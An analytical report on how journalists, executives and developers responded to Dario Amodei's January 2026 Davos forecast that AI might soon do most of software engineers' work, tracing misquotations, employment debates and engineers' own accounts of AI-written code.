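# How the software industry responded to Dario Amodei's January 2026 forecast that AI would soon do software engineers' work

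## What Amodei said at Davos on 20 January 2026

On 20 January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of the work of software engineers. He was speaking at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, in a half-hour discussion about the arrival of AI that matches people across almost all mental work. The forecast took up only one sentence, but it started several weeks of argument among journalists, technology executives and developers, much of it about what exactly he had predicted. His sentence was more hedged than a short summary of it suggests.

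### Anthropic and its coding tools

Before founding Anthropic, Amodei was a senior research scientist at Google Brain and then vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the model behind ChatGPT. In a public interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that he and his future co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they felt its leaders did not take the technology's risks seriously enough. Anthropic sells its Claude language models mainly to businesses. Amodei has put its yearly revenue at about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025.

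Programming tools played a large part in Anthropic's rise, so Amodei's forecast that models will soon do engineers' work is also a forecast of demand for what the company sells. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* raised this objection to an earlier forecast of his in 2025, and it is a fair reason for caution. But Amodei can watch Anthropic's own engineers work with its newest models, which few of his critics could do.

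The tool at issue was Claude Code, a coding agent. Older AI tools for programmers suggested the next line or function while a person typed. A coding agent takes a goal in ordinary language and works towards it with little or no human input at each step. According to Anthropic's product description, *Claude Code*, the agent reads the codebase (a program's full source code), plans an approach across several files, makes the changes and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error, changes the code and runs the tests again. The developer defines the goal, reviews the result and decides what goes into the finished product. By default, Claude Code asks permission before changing a file or running a command.

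An agent's ability is limited by the model it runs on, which in January 2026 was Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic on 24 November 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that compares models, ranked it second of the 148 it tracked at the time of release. Later in 2026 it ranked 61st of 240. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* that the model scored higher than any human applicant ever had on a two-hour take-home exam for its performance engineering team. A footnote adds that this result came from a method that makes several attempts and selects among them, and that without the time limit, the model equalled the best human score when working inside Claude Code.

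Anthropic itself said the exam does not test collaboration, communication or the instincts that engineers develop over years. Those are a considerable part of the job, so a forecast about the whole job has to cover them.

### The forecast and the argument around it

The panel, titled "The Day After AGI", ran from 12:30 to 13:00. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and apply knowledge across as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Amodei spoke alongside Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, moderated. The World Economic Forum published a transcript made by speech-recognition software. It contains small errors, but a second transcript, in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), has the same wording in the key passage.

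Minton Beddoes asked Amodei whether he stood by his prediction, made a year earlier in Paris, that by 2026 or 2027 there would be a model that could do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate, across many fields. She did not ask about software engineers. Amodei replied that he did not think the date would turn out to be far off, and then explained how he imagined such a model would come about.

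Amodei's forecast relied on a self-improvement loop. Developers build models that are good at coding and AI research, then use them to produce the next generation sooner, and that generation speeds up the one after it. As evidence that the loop had started, Amodei said that some engineers at Anthropic had told him they no longer wrote any code. They let the model write it, edited the result and did "the things around it".

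Amodei made his forecast immediately afterwards, saying "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from the model doing "most, maybe all of what SWEs [software engineers] do end to end". "End to end" means the whole of a piece of engineering work, from understanding what someone needs to running and maintaining the result, so the claim covered much more than writing code.

The sentence is a loose estimate, with three hedges before the date and a fourth in "maybe all". The window runs from 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027, counted from the day of the panel. Amodei named no test for whether the forecast had come true, and "most" could mean most tasks, most working hours or most of the value of the work. He also didn't say where this would happen. The sentence before it concerned Anthropic's own engineers and the sentence after it concerned the making of new models, so he arguably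 had the leading AI laboratories in mind, not a bank or a hospital with thirty-year-old software.

An engineer who lets a model write the code, then edits it and does the work around it, has handed over only part of the job. On stage, Amodei's only evidence that models would take over the rest within a year was the general speed of progress.

Amodei said that AI cannot speed up every part of the loop, and he named chips, chip manufacturing and model training time. A laboratory could automate all of its programming and still wait months for hardware or for a training run to finish. He concluded that Nobel-level AI could easily take a few years to arrive, but he found it very hard to see how it could take longer, and he guessed that it would come faster than people imagine. When Minton Beddoes asked at the end what would have changed by their next meeting, he again chose AI systems building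 AI systems as the biggest thing to watch.

### Capability, use and employment

Three kinds of claim are easy to confuse in this discussion. The first is about capability, or what a model can do when someone gives it a piece of engineering work. The second is about use, or how much of their work firms actually give to such models. (Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology from its first users to everyone else.) The third is about employment, or how many engineers have jobs and at what level of seniority. The Davos sentence is mainly a claim about capability, though it also suggests some use at the most advanced firms.

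Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A company may have a capable agent but keep it out of its payment systems for years because of security rules. Another may give nearly all of its coding to agents and still hire more engineers, because cheaper software makes more projects worth starting. Employment can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Minton Beddoes said on the panel that US unemployment had risen somewhat, but that the studies she and her colleagues had looked at attributed the rise to firms hiring too many people after the pandemic.

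She also asked whether Amodei stood by his forecast about employment. Fortune (2026) traces it to a May 2025 interview with Axios, in which he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. At Davos he kept to that timeline. He agreed that there had been no effect on the labour market when he first made the forecast, but thought there were now perhaps small beginnings in software and coding. He reported no cuts at Anthropic, but he could foresee a time when the company would need "less and not more people", first at the junior level and then at the intermediate level, and he said it was considering how to handle this sensibly.

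Amodei then asked why half of entry-level jobs would take up to five years to disappear if AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or a little longer. He attributed the difference to a lag as labour markets adapt. He noted that some 80% of people once farmed, and that as machines took over farming, workers moved to factories and later to knowledge work. He expected some of the same adjustment this time, but worried that in one to five years AI would be improving so quickly that it would overwhelm people's ability to adapt.

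So in Amodei's account, a model could do an engineer's whole job well before many engineers lost theirs, and employment figures alone can't show whether his forecast was right. In July 2026, as Fortune reported, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in an essay that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. That finding counts against fears of rapid job losses up to that date, but it isn't evidence of whether a model can take a software project from request to maintenance.

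### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis neither endorsed nor disputed Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months. He kept to his own forecast from the previous year, that there was a 50% chance of a system with all the cognitive capabilities of a human by the end of the decade. But he agreed that coding was a special case. He said coding and mathematics were easier to automate, partly because their output can be verified. A programmer or a coding agent can run a program against tests and learn within minutes whether it passes, which is how the agent corrects its own mistakes. In the natural sciences, someone may have to make the chemical compound or carry out the physics experiment to find out whether the model was right.

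Hassabis also thought that models lacked something, possibly one or two further ingredients. They could solve problems that people gave them, but coming up with the question or hypothesis was much harder. He was talking about science, but the same distinction arguably applies within software engineering. Tests can establish whether code meets its specification but not whether the specification describes what customers need, and an engineer who works end to end is responsible for both.

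Amodei and Hassabis differed less on the self-improvement loop than their timelines suggest. Hassabis said he could "definitely see that working" in coding and mathematics, but called it unknown whether the loop could close fully, with no human in it, because many fields are messier and robots and other hardware would slow things down. Amodei said the difference between their timelines came down to how fast the loop closes on coding. He said he would prefer Hassabis's slower timeline, but that competition with geopolitical adversaries prevented a slowdown.

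Their views on jobs were further apart, at least for the near term. Hassabis expected AI to disrupt some jobs and create new ones that were more valuable and perhaps more meaningful, as breakthrough technologies usually do. He thought the first effects on entry-level jobs and internships would come in 2026, and said he could already sense something like a slowdown in hiring. But he thought free or nearly free AI tools could more than make up for it. He would advise undergraduates to become extremely proficient with them, since even the people who build the models had no time to explore everything the current ones could do. This was his outlook for about the next five years, and he said the world would be in uncharted territory after AGI.

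### The interview with The Wall Street Journal

Amodei spoke about software work a second time that day, in a video interview. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*, a trade-press report, confirms that the interviewer was from The Wall Street Journal and that they spoke on Tuesday 20 January. Chiang's *Read With Me* reproduces the video's captions, in which Amodei mentions that he has just come from a panel with Hassabis.

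At Davos, Amodei said that some of Anthropic's engineering leads had stopped writing code and instead edited what Claude Opus wrote. He also said the company had built Claude Cowork, a newly released version of Claude Code for tasks other than programming, in about a week and a half, almost entirely with Opus. This example is more informative than the anecdote about editing because it concerns a whole product that reached customers. Still, Cowork was a new product adapted from an existing one, and the people who built it knew the tool unusually well. Most engineers work mainly on older, less tidy systems.

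Amodei also said in the interview that engineers who did only 10% of the work would still have a job or could move up a level. But "that's not going to last forever", because the models would do more and more. He expected software to become cheap, "maybe essentially free", so companies might no longer have to spread the cost of a program over many users, perhaps millions. He suggested that somebody might spend a few cents on an app to let the audience at that meeting talk to one another. But he also said that whole careers built over decades might disappear.

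PYMNTS led its report with the resulting economic forecast, a combination of high growth and high unemployment that has almost no precedent. Amodei said growth of 5% to 10% a year was compatible with 10% unemployment, although the two had never occurred together before.

Amodei also said that AI's ability to make whole apps end to end had advanced gradually and that Opus 4.5 had reached an inflection point, by which he meant the moment when people notice a change that has been under way for some time. He said that among Anthropic's customers, start-ups adopted AI very fast while traditional enterprises moved much more slowly. This difference in adoption makes it unlikely that he expected the whole industry to change over within the year.

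### The forecast of March 2025

Many developers heard the Davos remark with an earlier one in mind. On 10 March 2025, at a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said the world was not far from the point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He then said that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He stated the first forecast fairly firmly but the second only as a possibility.

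Later accounts often left out the next sentence of the Council on Foreign Relations transcript. Amodei said the programmer would still need to specify the conditions of the work, the overall app and the design, make the new code fit with code that others had written, and use common sense about whether a design was secure. As long as people still had to do some of these tasks, he said, AI would make human programmers more productive. But he thought AI would eventually take over these tasks, "all those little islands", as well.

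In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write the code but left the rest of the job to humans. At Davos he predicted that models would soon do most of the remaining work too. If AI wrote every line of code but engineers were still busy with design, security and maintenance, the Davos forecast would be wrong even though the earlier one had come true.

Press coverage in 2025 mostly left out such distinctions. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), published in Fortune three days after the event, reported the prediction that AI "will be writing 90% of all the code" in three to six months and said that, if correct, it could mean the loss of thousands of jobs. The caption under Amodei's photograph dropped the hedge from his twelve-month remark and stated that AI would write all code by the same time next year.

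By the autumn the six months had passed, and the verdicts were mostly harsh. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* (2025) asked Claude, which graded the forecast F, though this is weak evidence. The column also includes a more useful assessment from Rahul Sonwalkar, the founder of the start-up Julius AI. He would not have been surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see and use. He put the share significantly lower for backend code, which runs the infrastructure behind it. ITPro also judged the forecast unmet, and cited a survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 46% of developers did not trust the accuracy of AI output.

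Working engineers had a more basic complaint, that the forecast focused on the wrong thing. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), an NPR report from October, quotes the independent developer Simon Willison as saying, "Our job is not to type code into a computer." He said the job was to deliver systems that solve problems. Willison thought AI could plausibly write a high percentage of code, but that the work would need at least as many people as before. The engineer Colton Voege described agents that got stuck in "death spirals" of testing and retesting. Even Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, told NPR that an engineer should review every line.

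The most careful assessment, the LessWrong forum post *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by testing his 90% forecast only against Anthropic. In October he had told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within the company. When Benioff pressed him, he narrowed the claim to many teams, "not uniformly". The post, which relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged code (code that enters the shared codebase) on a minority of teams, and nearer half across the company. It also explained why the 90% figure, even if true, would be a poor measure of productivity. AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, such as scripts that someone runs once, so its share of the lines can rise sharply while engineers get only modestly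 more done.

The same author faulted Amodei for not admitting the miss, but noted that people often misquote him, especially by dropping the "may" from the twelve-month forecast. All of these judgements predate the release of Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. They gave developers good reason to distrust Amodei's dates, but were weaker evidence of what the newest tools could do by January.

The technology writer John Gruber later gave a milder verdict in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (March 2026), exactly when the year Amodei had allowed for the forecast was up. Gruber had marked the date in his calendar, expecting a laugh. Instead, he wrote that Amodei had not been exactly right because he had put the matter too glibly.

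## The first week: headlines, online reaction and the answers of other executives

Most people learned of Amodei's forecast from a headline or a post on X, and many of these differed from what he had said. On stage, he had made a loose guess about what a model might soon do. Three days later, a Fortune article reported him as saying that software engineers were six to twelve months from being obsolete.

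### From the transcript to the headlines

Amodei's wording began to change on the day of the panel, 20 January, when the X account @slow_developer quoted him as saying that models might be "doing all of what software engineers do end-to-end". In the World Economic Forum transcript, he says "most, maybe all". The omission was probably careless, since the account kept his "might" and mentioned that chip manufacturing and training time still limited progress. But it changed the forecast from most of the job, and maybe all of it, to the whole job, and news outlets repeated the shortened version. Windows Central's *Engineers don’t write code anymore* introduced the forecast with it, and Haider (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Models Will Replace Software Engineers In 6-12 Months*, embedded the post in a report for the financial news site Benzinga.

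Benzinga's headline changed "might" to "will". The article's quotation of Amodei omits "I don't know" and has the model doing most or all of what "we do end to end", perhaps because a person or software misheard "SWEs" as "we". According to a note at the end, Benzinga produced part of the article with AI tools and its editors reviewed it. The article does not mention Hassabis.

Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, used the milder "could" in the headline for the magazine Entrepreneur, but the article opened by saying Amodei believed engineers "may soon be an extinct species". It also called the occasion "an interview with The Economist", an understandable mistake, since The Economist's editor-in-chief moderated the panel. The mistake matters because Amodei brought up software engineers himself, in passing, while explaining how he thought more powerful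 AI would come about, whereas an interview suggests that a journalist asked about them and he gave a considered answer.

A month later, the developer Turkovic (2026) repeated the mistake in an essay, as did IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*, published in February. Both use Small's phrase about what software engineers "currently do", although Amodei did not say "currently". Both also end the quotation from Anthropic's engineers where Small does, at "I edit it", omitting "I do the things around it", which covers whatever else the job involves. These writers probably worked from Small's article, or from one another's, and not from the recording. IBTimes UK added that Amodei "did not frame his remarks as speculation", which is hard to reconcile with a sentence that begins "I think, I don't know".

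Some articles gave a fairly good account of the forecast under a much worse headline. Rahul M's (2026) *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'*, in the Indian newspaper The Free Press Journal, quoted the full sentence with its hedges and named both of the other people on stage. Windows Central also quoted the full sentence and reported Hassabis's doubt that the self-improvement loop could close completely.

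A few outlets understated the forecast. Storyboard18 and The American Bazaar reported it as a forecast about coding, which is less than Amodei had claimed and close to what he said some of his engineers had already handed over to AI. The newsletter The Rundown AI reported it correctly in one line. *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout* (Shontell, 2026) contained the most drastic paraphrase, which is a little surprising because Shontell is Fortune's editor-in-chief and was in Davos that week.

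| Source | Date (2026) | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| @slow_developer on X, embedded by Haider | 20 January | "doing all of what software engineers do" | "Most, maybe" has gone; "might" remains |
| The Rundown AI | 21 January | "may be just 6-12 months away"; "most, maybe all" | Nothing of substance |
| Small, Entrepreneur | 21 January | "Could Replace"; "an extinct species" | The work becomes the workers; the panel becomes an interview |
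| Haider, Benzinga | 21 January | "Will Replace Software Engineers" | "Might" becomes "will"; the work becomes the workers |
| Rahul M, The Free Press Journal | 21 January | "AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do" | The headline drops the hedges; the article keeps them |
| Windows Central | About 21 January | "about to eat the entire profession" | The headline is about the profession; the article quotes the full sentence |
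| Storyboard18 | 22 January | "most coding tasks" | The whole job shrinks to coding |
| The American Bazaar | About 22 January | "most routine software coding work" | The whole job shrinks to routine coding |
| Shontell, Fortune | 23 January | "six to 12 months from being obsolete" | The work becomes the workers; no hedge is left |

Dropping a hedge makes a forecast sound more certain than it was. Writing "replace" or "obsolete" changes the forecast from what a model can do to what happens to the people who do that work now. Amodei does expect AI to replace people too, but over one to five years and with a lag behind the technology. The headlines combined the outcome from his jobs forecast with the date from his capability forecast.

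Several press reports also misunderstood what Amodei had said about limits, and made his forecast sound more qualified than it was. He had mentioned chips and training time to explain why AI could not speed up every part of making new AI models. Small treated the same limits as a reason to doubt how fast engineers' work would change, and Rahul M described the loop as AI taking over software development from start to finish. A shortage of chips might delay the next model, but it has little to do with whether a finished model can maintain a payroll system.

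### Alarm and ridicule online

Small quoted an X user who wrote, "Software Engineering Will Be Automatable in 12 Months. Yeah, we're cooked." The first sentence was among the most widely shared lines, and other users presented it as a quotation from Amodei, but it is not his and does not appear in the Forum's transcript. It omits his "might" and "most" and keeps only the later end of his range. A second user whom Small quoted was much closer to the original, and took the forecast to mean that engineers would become editors.

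Turkovic later divided the first reaction into panic on developer forums and dismissal by senior engineers. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026), a forum post from 22 January, collected the main arguments for dismissing the forecast, beginning with Amodei's record. It compared his March 2025 forecast about AI-written code, his defence of it in October and the Davos remark, and concluded that the predicted date always stayed six to twelve months away.

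The joke implies that Amodei made one prediction three times, which isn't quite accurate. His March and January forecasts covered different amounts of the job, and in October he defended his March forecast rather than making a new one. His record is still a good reason to discount his dates.

Many people compared Amodei with Tesla, which, according to the post, promised in 2016, 2017 and 2018 to deliver full self-driving cars within two years. The comparison is reasonable in one respect, because the last part of the job may be the hardest to automate in both driving and engineering, and a system that handles most situations still needs a person for the rest. It is weaker in another, because a car that makes a mistake on the road cannot try again, whereas a coding agent can test and correct its program before anyone uses it.

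Critics also argued that Anthropic depends on investors who believe transformative AI is near, so a forecast of six to twelve months helps it raise funds, though one added that this did not make the forecast false. Minton Beddoes had mentioned on stage that Anthropic was raising a new round at an extraordinary valuation.

The post's best evidence came from Anthropic itself. In late 2025 the company published a study of how its own engineers used Claude. The engineers reported using it for about 60% of their coding-related work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only between 0 and 20% of their work. They mostly used it for debugging and understanding existing code, and they tended to hand over tasks that were dull or where quality was not critical. About 27% of the work they did with Claude, such as building some dashboards, would not have been done otherwise. A company spokesperson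 pointed out that the sample was small. Even so, these engineers had better access to Claude than almost anyone, and most were far from handing over a whole job. For the forecast to come true, the share of work they could fully delegate would have had to rise steeply within a year.

The post's figures from GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, are less useful. GitHub's assistant Copilot generated about 46% of the code in files where developers had switched it on, and they accepted roughly 30% of its suggestions. The acceptance rate measures an older kind of tool and is little help in judging a coding agent.

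Some developers disagreed with the ridicule. One called the previous three months "the most monumental shift in the way I work" in 15 years as a software engineer, and another reported writing almost no code at work and delivering much faster. The author guessed that such people made up 15% to 20% of those commenting, and noticed that their comments got single-digit votes while sceptical ones got hundreds. Votes reflect what a forum likes to hear, so they don't show who was right. Simon Willison and Colton Voege, who had criticised such forecasts the previous autumn, both wrote software for a living, so the author's explanation that the split was between practitioners and onlookers does not fit very well.

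The post also used the name "Jevons paradox" for the argument that cheaper software could keep engineers in work. When steam engines began to use coal more efficiently, Britain burned more coal, because steam became economical for many more purposes. The argument counters the headlines about replacement but is consistent with Amodei's sentence, because engineers could stay in work even if AI wrote nearly all of the code.

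In late February, users in a small thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, discussed Anthropic's hiring. The user kylem866 had compiled the company's monthly openings for software engineers and compared them with its executives' statements about AI replacing engineers. Openings had risen 170% since January 2025. The rise suggests that Anthropic still needed engineers, but Amodei had only predicted that it would need fewer at some point in the future. Anthropic's revenue had also grown about tenfold in a year, so it would probably have advertised more jobs even if each engineer did much more work.

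The only other commenter had started programming eight months earlier and had since released an app that took payments and processed audio, which would have been impossible without AI. This person still chose the architecture and fixed bugs at two in the morning, and expected the influx of new builders to increase demand for experienced engineers. This is only one case, but it illustrates the Jevons argument from the perspective of someone who would not otherwise have written software.

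### The quarrel over visas and Indian engineers

The invented quotation did the most damage in an argument about immigration. The American Bazaar reported that an X user attributed it to Amodei and asked why the United States still imported workers on H-1B visas, which let American employers hire foreign specialists for a limited period. Indian software engineers hold a large share of these visas. The user added that if the forecast was right, India's "tech talent" could be "nearly worthless in the next few years". The post drew more than 400 comments, many from Indians who objected to it.

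Some people dismissed the forecast. Vin Nair, who founded a rock band in the United Arab Emirates, wrote that India "isn't scared of some tech startup prediction". An Indian developer asked why AI would wipe out only India's engineers and not those of the United States or anywhere else. The objection was sound, because nothing in Amodei's remark depends on nationality. A model that could do the whole job could do it as readily for an engineer in Ohio as for one in Hyderabad, regardless of visa status.

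Prashant Hegde, the founder of the Indian company Floto, agreed that the disruption would reach everyone and called it a generational issue. But he thought Indian engineers were adapting quickly, and reported that even interns were using Claude Code to build systems faster than ever. He told Americans to worry less about the H-1B than about what he called the "internet" visa, because a company that wants to replace an American worker needs only someone, anywhere, with a laptop and an internet connection.

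Hegde's argument is strongest if Amodei was partly wrong. A cheaper engineer abroad with the same agent is a serious competitor as long as agents need skilled people to direct them, but if agents come to do all the work, that engineer loses it too. The exchange started from a sentence that Amodei never said. The people in it argued over who would bear the loss, and none of them disputed what the models could do.

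### What executives told Fortune

Business leaders at Davos mostly talked about jobs in general. In more than a dozen meetings with senior executives there, Shontell heard opinions ranging from the replacement of all jobs to growth in employment over the next decade. On 23 January, Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, who was also in Davos, covered the disagreement among the field's leaders in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026). Four days later, *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast* (Kahn, 2026) covered the companies that would have to use the technology.

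On 26 January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) set out the risks of powerful AI in some 20,000 words and repeated his forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs. Kahn compared the executives' views with this forecast and had the sense that few of them agreed with it. However, he had spoken to them the week before, and in his account most of them describe their own companies and do not reply to Amodei directly.

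Srinivas Tallapragada, Salesforce's chief engineering and customer success officer, told Kahn that AI was changing roles at the company and that it was investing heavily in retraining. Internal candidates made up 50% of its hires in 2025, up from a historical average of 19%. Some customer support agents had become "forward deployed engineers", who help customers set up AI agents on site.

This striking share could have risen because Salesforce moved more of its own staff into new posts or because it hired fewer people from outside. Suppose a company normally fills 1,000 posts a year, 190 of them with its own staff. If it cuts outside recruitment from 810 people to 190 and retrains nobody extra, internal candidates still account for half of its hires. Salesforce may well have moved many more people than before, but the percentage alone doesn't establish that. There is some reason to wonder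 whether outside hiring fell, which would hurt people looking for their first job. Windows Central recalled that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, had said in 2025 that the company was "seriously debating" whether to hire software engineers, given how much its AI agents had raised productivity.

Ravi Kumar, chief executive of the IT services company Cognizant, responded most directly to the claim about entry-level work. He said Cognizant was hiring more graduates than ever because they learned quickly, often arrived with AI skills and could be as productive as more experienced staff with AI's help. Kahn countered that a growing number of studies, including some on software development, suggested that experienced people gained most from AI, since they could judge its work and give it more precise instructions.

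Kumar replied that companies also needed experienced employees because they were good at "problem finding", which he called the most important role left to humans as AI does more of the problem solving. Hassabis had drawn a similar distinction on the panel between answering a question and thinking of one. But Kumar also said that people earn the right to find problems by knowing how to solve them. If AI solves the problems that graduates used to learn on, it is not clear how they will become the experienced staff he wants. His hiring plans are evidence against a collapse in entry-level jobs at one company in early 2026, but they do not resolve this difficulty.

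Raj Sharma, a global managing partner at the professional services firm EY, argued that AI opens new markets. Mid-sized companies have tax affairs complicated enough to need experts, but could not pay what EY charged larger clients. With AI agents, a smaller team of tax specialists can now serve them at a profit. Sharma valued this market at $6 billion and said EY could pursue it "without firing a single employee". This is the Jevons argument again, now with an estimate of the market's size, and it is the strongest of the executives' cases because Sharma explains where the extra work would come from. But these companies presumably already had someone to do their taxes, so EY may take some of this work from other accountants. EY could also keep every employee and still hire fewer beginners than before.

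Scott Galloway, a marketing professor and technology investor, said at a Fortune dinner in Davos that every earlier technology had created more jobs than it destroyed. He saw no reason to expect anything else from AI, though he allowed that some existing workers might lose their jobs in the short term. Amodei had already addressed this argument on stage with his example of farm workers. The two may disagree less than it seems about the next few years, because Amodei's forecast covers one to five years, which is largely the short term in which Galloway allowed for job losses.

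Shontell also spoke to the chief executive of an Asian technology company, whom Shontell considered an optimist, and heard a similar view. The executive expected employment to fall steeply over the next few years and then rise steeply as AI created jobs. The executive planned to keep the company's workforce at about its present size and move people into new roles. An optimist of this kind expects much the same as Amodei over the period his forecast covered.

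A Big Tech executive, also unnamed, was even more pessimistic, insisting that AI would assist workers at first but was ultimately a human "substitute". The executive thought improving models would take over nearly every job, one after another. The executive observed, as Amodei had, that many engineers had already stopped writing code, and considered call-centre and customer support staff well on their way to irrelevance. Shontell gives no reason for the prediction beyond these examples. Still, the executive's comments suggest that Amodei was less isolated than Kahn's headline implies, and that some who agreed with him preferred to do so anonymously.

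Among those who spoke openly, Bill McDermott of the business software company ServiceNow said he had vowed a few years earlier not to lay anyone off. He said agents now did some of his IT department's work, and the people who used to do it either managed the agents or retrained for other roles through an in-house programme. Taso Du Val, whose company Toptal runs a network of freelancers, saw demand rising in many areas. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the Trump administration's adviser on AI, thought current job numbers gave little support to the worry, and feared that pessimism would make the United States lose its race with China.

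Amodei would not have contested the job numbers, since he too saw only small effects so far. A promise like McDermott's is also weak evidence against his forecast, because it protects only people who already have a job. Companies can eliminate entry-level jobs without dismissing anyone if they stop filling them.

These speakers had commercial interests. Salesforce and ServiceNow sell AI agents to other companies, and Cognizant and EY earn fees from advising on and installing such technology. Their customers would rather hear that AI brings growth and retraining than layoffs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, similarly called Amodei's essay a marketing message as well as a sincere warning. However, the executives had first-hand knowledge of how large organisations take up AI, which Amodei mostly sees from the outside.

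Their examples are also more consistent with Amodei's essay than Kahn's contrast suggests. In the essay, he distinguished companies that use AI to do the same work with fewer people from companies that use it to do more with the same number, and he wanted to steer customers towards the second approach where possible. He also urged employers to find new roles for staff whose jobs AI had disrupted. EY and Salesforce were doing roughly what he recommended. But he expected the market to produce both approaches anyway, and these examples don't show how common the first will be.

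Almost none of this bears on what Amodei had said about software engineers. No executive in either report explained why a model couldn't take a piece of software from request to maintenance by January 2027. The executive who came closest to the subject, who was anonymous and believed AI would substitute for workers, agreed with Amodei.

### Kahn's argument about diffusion

Kahn had a more general reason to doubt the forecast. He thought Amodei had been largely right about AI's capabilities but wrong about how quickly other companies would adopt it. His example was Amodei's forecast of March 2025. In Kahn's view, AI did come to write up to 90% of the code at Anthropic, but only between 25% and 40% at other software companies. He inferred that Amodei "may have a skewed sense" of how quickly companies outside the technology industry can adopt AI.

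Kahn's general point is plausible, but his example supports it less well than he assumed. He gave the deadline as the end of 2025 in one article and as six to nine months in the other, whereas Amodei had said three to six months. He cited Claude Cowork as evidence of Anthropic's success, but that was a single product, new in January 2026. A LessWrong post from the previous October had put the share of code written by AI nearer to half across the company. If so, Amodei's forecast was premature even for his own engineers, and slow adoption elsewhere can't be the whole explanation.

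Kumar gave Kahn a more concrete account of why adoption is slow. To get a good return from AI, a company has to redesign whole workflows rather than just automate a few steps. It also has to supply its agents with the right data and tools, decide how to govern agents and people together, and keep retraining its staff. All of this takes money and time. Kumar thought American companies could gain $4.5 trillion in productivity from the models that already existed. If he is right, many firms were held back less by what AI could do than by their own organisation, and another leap in capability would not quickly change how they used it. Kumar's company sells help with such reorganisations, but his description probably fits a bank that has to connect an agent to decades of undocumented software.

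Amodei did not deny any of this. As Kahn acknowledged, the essay predicts AI as capable as all humans within two years and attributes the slower loss of jobs to the time such AI would take to spread. Amodei and Kahn disagreed about how long that would take. Kahn's figures offer some support for both positions, because he also noted that the share of AI-written code at most businesses had been close to zero only three years before. Software may be the field where the delay is shortest, since a developer can start using a coding agent in an afternoon, while an entire tax department would need longer to adopt AI.

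## Late January: engineers who said AI wrote all their code

On stage at Davos, Amodei offered as evidence that some Anthropic engineers, whom he did not name, had stopped writing code. By the end of January, prominent programmers at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere had publicly said much the same about themselves, and reporters cited them alongside his forecast. Unlike most of the executives in Fortune's reports, these programmers were describing their own daily work. But they mostly discussed who wrote the code, while Amodei's forecast covered a software engineer's whole job.

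### Cherny, roon and Dahl

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, made the most widely quoted of these statements. He wrote on X in late January that AI had written 100% of his code for more than two months and that he didn't "even make small edits by hand". He had shipped 22 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase, submitted for review before merging) the day before and 27 the day before that. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported the post for Fortune on 29 January and presented it as echoing Amodei's remarks.

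The daily totals are high, but a pull request can be any size. In December, Cherny had reported 259 pull requests over thirty days, with 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He therefore averaged about nine pull requests a day, with some 150 added lines in each, so either the two days in January were unusually busy or he had begun to divide his work into smaller pieces. The code grew by only about 2,000 lines over the month. Replacing code is often good engineering, but these totals don't show how much of the month's work was new.

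At a conference in June, Cherny said he had not written a line of code by hand in about eight months (Fortune, 2026). However, he was an unusual case because his own team built the product he was using and his company sold it.

The OpenAI researcher who posts on X as roon gave the same figure. Asked how much of his coding AI did, he answered, "100%, I don't write code anymore." In a separate post, quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic, OpenAI Engineers Say AI Now Writes 100% of Their Code*, he called programming a "requisite pain" and said he did not miss it at all. OpenAI has its own coding agent, Codex, so roon had no reason to promote Anthropic's, though he had a similar interest in the success of such tools.

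According to The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"*, roon also predicted that many developers would soon admit they no longer fully understood the AI-written code they were submitting. He thought this would eventually cause system failures that were harder to debug than usual, although someone would still fix them.

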